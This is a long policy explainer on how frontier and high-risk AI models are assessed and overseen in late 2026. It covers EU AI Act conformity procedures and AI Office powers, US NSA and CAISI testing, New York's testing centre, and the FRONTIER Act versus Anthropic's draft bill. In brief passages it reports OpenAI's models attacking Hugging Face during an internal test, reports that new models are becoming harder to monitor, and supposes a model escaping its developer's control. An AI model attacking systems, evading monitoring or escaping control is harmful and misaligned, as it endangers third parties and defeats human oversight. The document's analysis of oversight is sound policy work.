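
### Which systems are high-risk?

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires little or nothing of most other AI. "High-risk" systems fall in between. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses people's credit, and systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. AI used as a safety component in a product, for instance in robot-assisted surgery, can also be high-risk. The classification depends on what a system is for, so the same language model may need a full assessment in a recruitment tool but none in a recipe app.

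### From requirements to a CE mark

The maker of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, use suitable data for training and testing, and write technical documentation. The system must keep logs, allow a person to oversee it, and be sufficiently accurate, robust and secure. The maker also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

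The Act doesn't define how accurate a system has to be. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill in such details. A maker that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements covered by the standard unless they have evidence otherwise. Makers may ignore the standards, but then they must show some other way that they comply.

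Someone must then check the system against the requirements. In one procedure, called internal control, the maker does this itself by reviewing its quality system, documentation and development process. In the other, the check is done by a *notified body*, an organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has found competent and independent. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate. In both procedures, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. If a notified body was involved, its identification number appears next to the mark.

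### A face-recognition system and a hiring tool

Suppose one company sells software that searches a stadium's camera footage for banned fans, and another sells software that ranks job applicants. Both systems are high-risk and must meet the same requirements, but the law (European Commission, *Article 43*) prescribes different procedures for them.

The company selling the hiring software must use internal control. It might give the software pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, correct any difference in the ranking, and record the results in its documentation. Then it signs the declaration and can start selling. No outsider has to see the test results before the software goes on sale, although authorities can demand the documentation later.

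The face-recognition company may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue when standards are missing. If neither exists, or if the company has followed only part of a standard, it must use a notified body. The notified body examines the quality system and the documentation. It can demand more tests or run its own and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to four years. If the software is for the police or immigration authorities, a public supervisor replaces the private body.

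If both companies replaced the AI model inside their software, this would probably be a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system complies. Both companies would then have to repeat their assessments. This is stricter than the Chinese system, in which a new version of a model can usually keep its old filing number. But the hiring company would again assess its own system, and it would also be the first to judge whether the change was substantial. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the maker specified in advance don't trigger a new assessment.

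Biometrics is the only one of the Act's eight listed areas of use in which a system may need assessment by a notified body. The Commission can extend this assessment to the other seven, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies. AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure. If a notified body already examines the device, it will also examine the AI.

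### The postponement

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table shows how the timetable changed.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
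| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators explained that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 countries had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

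Under the original timetable, without standards or common specifications, the face-recognition company would have needed a notified body and might not have found one. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from the Danish standards organisation (ds.dk), describes the postponement as partly a way to get standards and guidance to companies before the requirements apply. But the new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again.

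The Omnibus makes it easier to find notified bodies for regulated products. A body that already assesses medical devices, for instance, may also assess the AI in them if it meets certain conditions, and it has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Biometric systems have no similar arrangement, so countries have to designate bodies specifically for them. The Omnibus also lists the types of technology for which a body must show competence, including generative AI and "emerging" technologies such as agents.

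Some of the guidance for high-risk systems is still in draft. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template that some organisations will need when they assess how their use of a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with existing product rules.

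Even after the new dates, many older systems won't need an assessment. If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, its maker has to comply only after significantly changing the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without an assessment. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030.

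### Rules for the most capable models

A frontier model may be part of a certified system without being certified itself. For example, if OpenAI built face-recognition software on one of its models, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, would usually be responsible for any outside assessment of that software. The Omnibus requires the Commission to delegate the tests to notified bodies, which the developer would pay. The certificate would cover the software in its intended use, but not other uses of the model.

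The model itself comes under the rules for general-purpose AI. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable.

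Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The developer doesn't have to satisfy a notified body or wait for official approval before launching the model.

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to set out in advance which risks it would find unacceptable. It then tests each model against those limits and sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The report is similar to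 a safety case, but the company sets the limits and decides whether the model meets them.

Signing the Code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. Developers may use the Code to show compliance, but the Omnibus makes clear that the Code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

### What the AI Office can demand

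The Commission's powers over general-purpose models come from four articles of the Act. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that it had used any powers beyond those in the first article.

| Article | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | First requests sent on 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so | None |
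| 93 | Order corrective measures, including withdrawal from the market | None |
| 101 | Fine the developer | None |

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, even if it doesn't suspect the developer of breaking the law. Before either kind of evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also talk to the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

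Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission next issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during use. Its testers may get as much access as the developer's own employees, and the developer must not impose limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation. On paper, this is far more access than companies voluntarily give most outside evaluators.

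The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. This would help to keep held-out questions secret.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. Many experienced evaluators have worked for the large AI companies, so applying this test strictly could leave few candidates. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude experts with such ties, but a developer can object to an expert it thinks isn't independent. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

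Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with them and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can act sooner, and even stop the developer from putting a model on the market, if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to people's health or safety.

It is less clear how far the Commission can intervene before launch in other cases. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release, but the Act generally exempts pre-release testing. The July attack on Hugging Face began during such a test. Uuk (2026), summarising a *New York Times* article in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, wrote that this put the attack in a "murky area for enforcement". The Commission might therefore have plenty of power over a model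 on sale but much less over a more dangerous one that the company uses only for research.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after its new powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's earlier approach had been very cooperative but that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

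In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions could lead to an evaluation, and the AI Office could already have started one without announcing it.

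Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", according to 高. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, also criticised the enforcement and argued that the Commission's working methods did not suit such rapid change.

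A shortage of staff may be part of the explanation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in late July, and the *New York Times* put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 in September. These staff have to read the companies' reports, investigate incidents and prepare any evaluations. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources" but doesn't specify a budget or a number of staff.

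### Should Europe certify frontier models?

Critics object that Europe's priorities are the wrong way round. By 2028 a small company will need a conformity assessment to sell software that ranks CVs, while a developer will still need no certificate to release a model that can break into a company's network. A biased hiring tool can seriously harm applicants, but it can't attack a hospital or help someone make a weapon. Critics argue that if outside assessment is worthwhile for face recognition, it should be even more worthwhile for a model that could endanger people who have never used it.

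The reply is that product certification works badly for something that changes so quickly. A notified body might still be examining the documentation of one version when the next appears. An assessor can also decide what counts as an error in a hiring tool because the tool has a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has countless uses. Europe was late with standards even for much simpler systems, so if the Act had also required certificates for frontier models, the EU might have had to postpone those rules too. The Act's present rules for models took effect on time.

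This is a good argument against a certificate that lasts four years, but not against regular testing by the state. Article 92 already allows the AI Office to investigate systemic risks, so the office could test the leading models soon after each major release and publish what it safely can, without issuing certificates. The critics' comparison also makes the assessment of hiring tools sound more rigorous than it will be, because the makers will check their own tools. Authorities will depend heavily on companies' own accounts of their tests for both hiring tools and frontier models.

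The Future Society and two other civil society organisations made a similar point about frontier models in an open letter to EU leaders, supported by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. As Uuk reported in November, they warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computing power and evaluation results. They also asked it to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The Commission could do all this under the present law, but would probably need a much larger team.

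## How does the United States test models without requiring it?

No federal law requires an American company to show the government a model before releasing it, but several companies did so in the summer of 2026. OpenAI worked closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. American officials have a good deal of access to models despite having few legal powers over them, while the European Commission has strong powers that it has barely used.

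Two parts of the government do most of the testing. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and defends American military ones, has led a separate, secret process.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created that process on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and this one lets companies choose whether to take part. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, but didn't have to give it a say in the decisions.

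The agencies' first task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the president's science adviser and the heads of other cybersecurity offices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to mean that the director decides which models are above the threshold as well as where it lies. The wording might refer only to setting the threshold, but the order doesn't give the decision about individual models to anyone else.

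The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to strengthen their own defences or those of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

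Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe them as coming before its public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch.

The order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

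Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order to create a licence, but the clause doesn't ban licensing. Officials keep any powers other laws give them, and Congress can still pass a compulsory scheme.

The order also relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It added that federal systems storing sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

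### What is known about the August framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had commented on a draft, along with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Officials had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

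Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters about the briefing, particularly for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| | Known from the order, officials or leaks | Secret or undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | They measure hacking ability | The tasks and the scoring |
| Covered models | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks | The threshold, and what "state-of-the-art" means |
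| Security | Restricted staff access, secure storage and detailed access logs | The full terms on confidentiality and use |
| Reviewers | Officials from several offices | How they divide the work |
| Participants | Many of the companies at the briefing | Which companies have joined |
| Trusted partners | They get covered models early | Who they are, and whether allied governments qualify |

The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release. Chinese companies probably would not submit their models to the NSA anyway, and CAISI can test those models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2. The exemption is still large, because an American developer could release a strong open model without any review. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering including open models.

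Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing this late means the tested model is similar to the final product, but it does little to prevent accidents that happen earlier, such as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

It is unclear how many developers take part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly pressed Meta in June to submit its models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 27 August 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director had not said which companies were participating. According to Semafor, firms that officials didn't brief may stay out because they know too little about the scheme. Some people outside the process also think secrecy favours large companies, which can ask officials what the rules mean.

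### Should the NSA be both standard-setter and examiner?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the tests are badly designed, or officials misread a result, no outside expert can notice. The federation also criticises the lack of published criteria for trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a bank or a security company.

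Its remedy is to put an independent assessor between the developers and the officials. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from the *federally funded research and development centers*, non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

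The federation concedes that this would take extra time and money, but considers this manageable because the laboratories already work for the Defense Department. That relationship also limits their independence, because the NSA is part of the same department. An assessor might catch a technical mistake and still be reluctant to defy its main customer. The results would presumably stay classified too, so the public would have to trust two organisations instead of one.

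There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. The NSA may know hacking techniques that it uses against foreign governments, and a test based on them could be more realistic than anything a civilian laboratory could write. Publishing such a test would warn those governments and spoil the test. If the threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and foreign spies would know which models were most worth stealing. The NSA was also a practical choice. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University.

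None of this explains why the framework's ordinary rules are secret. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The White House official said only that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Publishing the access period, the security requirements and the names of participating companies would not reveal any test questions. The lawyers at Ropes & Gray also point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that foreign developers may be unwilling to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

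### CAISSI's changing position

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That November it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project.

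The institute's future looked doubtful after Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported fears of heavy staff cuts that February. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive. The institute survived as CAISI and published a series of evaluations of Chinese models.

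In April 2026 the administration hired a former Anthropic researcher to run CAISI, then dismissed the new director within days. Chris Fall took over, and on 5 May the office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Five leading American developers had thus agreed, on paper, to tests by a civilian agency.

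The office's position has since weakened. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking about this since August.

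The word "research" may be too broad. CAISSI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and its draft guidance on uplift trials in November, and NIST lists new CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But CAISSI seems to have stopped publishing results for particular models, which are more useful than guidance to a hospital choosing a product or a legislator questioning a company.

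In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited *The Information*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to AI decisions.

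Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might give the office more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Outsiders would have some chance of noticing political interference if CAISI regularly published its results, but otherwise they have to rely on leaks.

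### New York's testing centre

On 10 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York would test AI models itself. State researchers will check companies' work rather than rely on the companies' claims, as Shanklin (2026) reported in *New York will independently test AI models*. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will be at Binghamton University, a state university, and will use computers from Empire AI, a public programme, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). The center will also train specialists, whom CAISSI and the companies may well try to hire.

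The money consists of a $30 million gift from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state and its university system, according to Sina Finance's *纽约州州长霍楚尔推出全美首个州级AI测试项目* (2026). The total is more than five times CAISSI's annual funding, though the gift is not an annual budget. The centre is due to open before 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act, New York's main AI safety law, takes effect. The act requires companies operating in the state to submit detailed safety plans, and Hochul's administration wants the centre's researchers to review them.

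The centre will have much less access than the federal testers. Its researchers will see only what the law requires companies to disclose, and models still under development will remain confidential, so they could not have examined GPT-5.6 before its launch. They can test a released model as any customer could and compare its behaviour with the company's safety plan. But a university laboratory has good reasons to publish, so New Yorkers might learn more from its limited tests than from the NSA's, even though the NSA's are better.

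The federal government could also challenge the RAISE Act, since Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI regulations. If a court blocked the act, the centre could continue its research but might lose access to the company documents it is supposed to check.

### When the tester is also a customer

A company can legally refuse a federal test, but it may also want to sell to the government. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security" after it declined to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, which gave other developers reason to worry about refusing the government. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

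In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. KQ2 reported that officials were concerned that people could get around the models' safeguards, and that they let the models return after working with the company on security. The export controls didn't depend on Executive Order 14409, so the order's clause on licensing didn't protect Anthropic. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to customers that officials had approved.

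Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. His description fits the treatment of Anthropic in June better than it fits the framework, under which no company is publicly known to have suffered for refusing a test. Ropes & Gray expect subtler pressure from customers, who may treat participation as a minimum standard if most large developers take part, and ask why a company stayed out.

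Defenders of the scheme can answer that customers often inspect what they buy. A military that plans to rely on a model has good reason to look for its weaknesses, and may test it more thoroughly than a regulator that has no use for it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which also shows that a developer can say no to the government, though not without consequences.

The government is also a customer, which could affect its judgement. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA therefore has to judge how dangerous a model's hacking ability is while having its own uses for that ability. It might report the danger accurately and still want the developer to keep the ability in the model.

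The order provides for limits on how the government may use a model during its 30 days of access. The unpublished terms determine whether the NSA may use the model for real operations then. Those terms matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to submit a model, and the White House could publish them without disclosing anything about the tests.

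## Should the state test models itself or license private evaluators?

The NSA may want to use the hacking abilities it tests for. A private evaluator would have no such interest, but the company whose model it judged would normally pay it. In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress proposed relying on private evaluators and using government licences to keep them honest. Under their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a licensed evaluator is called an *independent verification organisation*, or IVO.

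The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

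### Which companies need an IVO?

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers above it in the table. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
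| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

A company has to exceed both financial thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and need neither an auditor nor an IVO. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

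The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and doesn't need a licence. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's protections are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its "catastrophic risk", which is the risk that it contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control.

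An IVO therefore has to estimate benefits as well as dangers. Suppose it thinks a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, an expected loss of $500 million a year. If the model's benefits are worth $5 billion a year, the model passes a simple comparison of the two, though many people would find that risk unacceptable. Two IVOs could also agree on every test result but disagree about whether the model passed. The under secretary can reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

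### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan to the under secretary. The plan describes the organisation's tests, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that developers fix problems, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

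The under secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, seriously departs from its plan or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified lacks acceptable protections, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to make the recommended repairs. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report their doubts, though some might recommend every conceivable repair to protect themselves.

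Under the bill, annual auditors and the developers they audit can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditors' pay can't depend on the results. The under secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, including a requirement to disclose funding. The developer would still choose its own IVO.

This system would take time to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the under secretary granted the first licence three months later, very large developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire an IVO. If no applicant qualified for a licence, this duty would never begin.

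### Access and reports

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to staff, systems, unredacted records and anything else it reasonably needs. This is close to what embedded evaluators have asked for. The developer may set only narrow security rules, and the IVO must report any important limits on its access. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally, so an IVO could examine the kind of internal hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

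The IVO sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't soften it before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether those fixes are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

These deadlines would help with a problem that researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center identified: the public usually can't tell whether a company has responded to a serious finding. But the developer's response goes to the under secretary, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the public might learn about a fault without learning whether anyone had fixed it.

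A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, about a fifth of annual revenue for a company just inside the top tier. IVOs are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes that involve models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, a small evaluator might be unable to get insurance, but it also removes one reason to be careful.

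### Emergency orders and state laws

An IVO can't stop a model, but it must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer can also request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.

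To restrict the model for longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making new findings. A court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but it generally can't review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

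This would be the only procedure by which federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could therefore challenge export controls like those that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 if officials cited such a risk to justify them, but probably not if they gave another reason.

States could no longer impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office, this clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, an audit law. State attorneys general could choose to receive the IVOs' reports and sue developers over violations. But the clause has no delayed start, so states might lose these powers up to a year before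 developers needed their first federal audit.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating a different bill in Congress, and *Politico* published the draft on 16 October 2026. It uses similar thresholds for catastrophic harm and also relies on private evaluators, but gives the government much less control over them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*; Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

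| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Organisations that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | The under secretary sets them | The department can't set any |
| Payment | The developer hires the IVO, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come | The developer may pay if the amount doesn't depend on the result |
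| Imminent danger | The IVO tells the secretary within 72 hours | The evaluator tells the department within 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department asks |
| Role of the courts | Overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decide every question "without deference" to the department or evaluators |
| State laws on audits and reporting | Overridden | Overridden, and states also can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

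Suppose an evaluator concludes on a Monday that a model could escape its developer's control and cause a disaster. Under either bill, the department would know by Thursday. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend the model that day. Anthropic's draft would require officials to first prepare their own case and persuade a judge, who would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

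Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that courts already act quickly against dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic has some reason to worry, because in 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's models and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken provisional order could also keep a model off the market for weeks before a court could normally review the order.

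Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so officials should be able to restrict a model first and argue in court afterwards. The developer's chosen evaluator might also be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for emergencies, though Congress could allow a court to review provisional orders within days.

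Hashim found some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws and said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes in the process. He had not read the text, and said staff had gone beyond their task after some congressional offices asked for legislative language, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

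### An industry authority and Britain's roadmap

The largest developers may set rules for evaluators before Congress does. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

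The authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and decide who qualifies as an auditor. Members of the working group disagree about whether it should also test models. Some think CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, lacks the resources to do all the necessary testing, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and critics fear that the authority could later become a barrier to such competitors.

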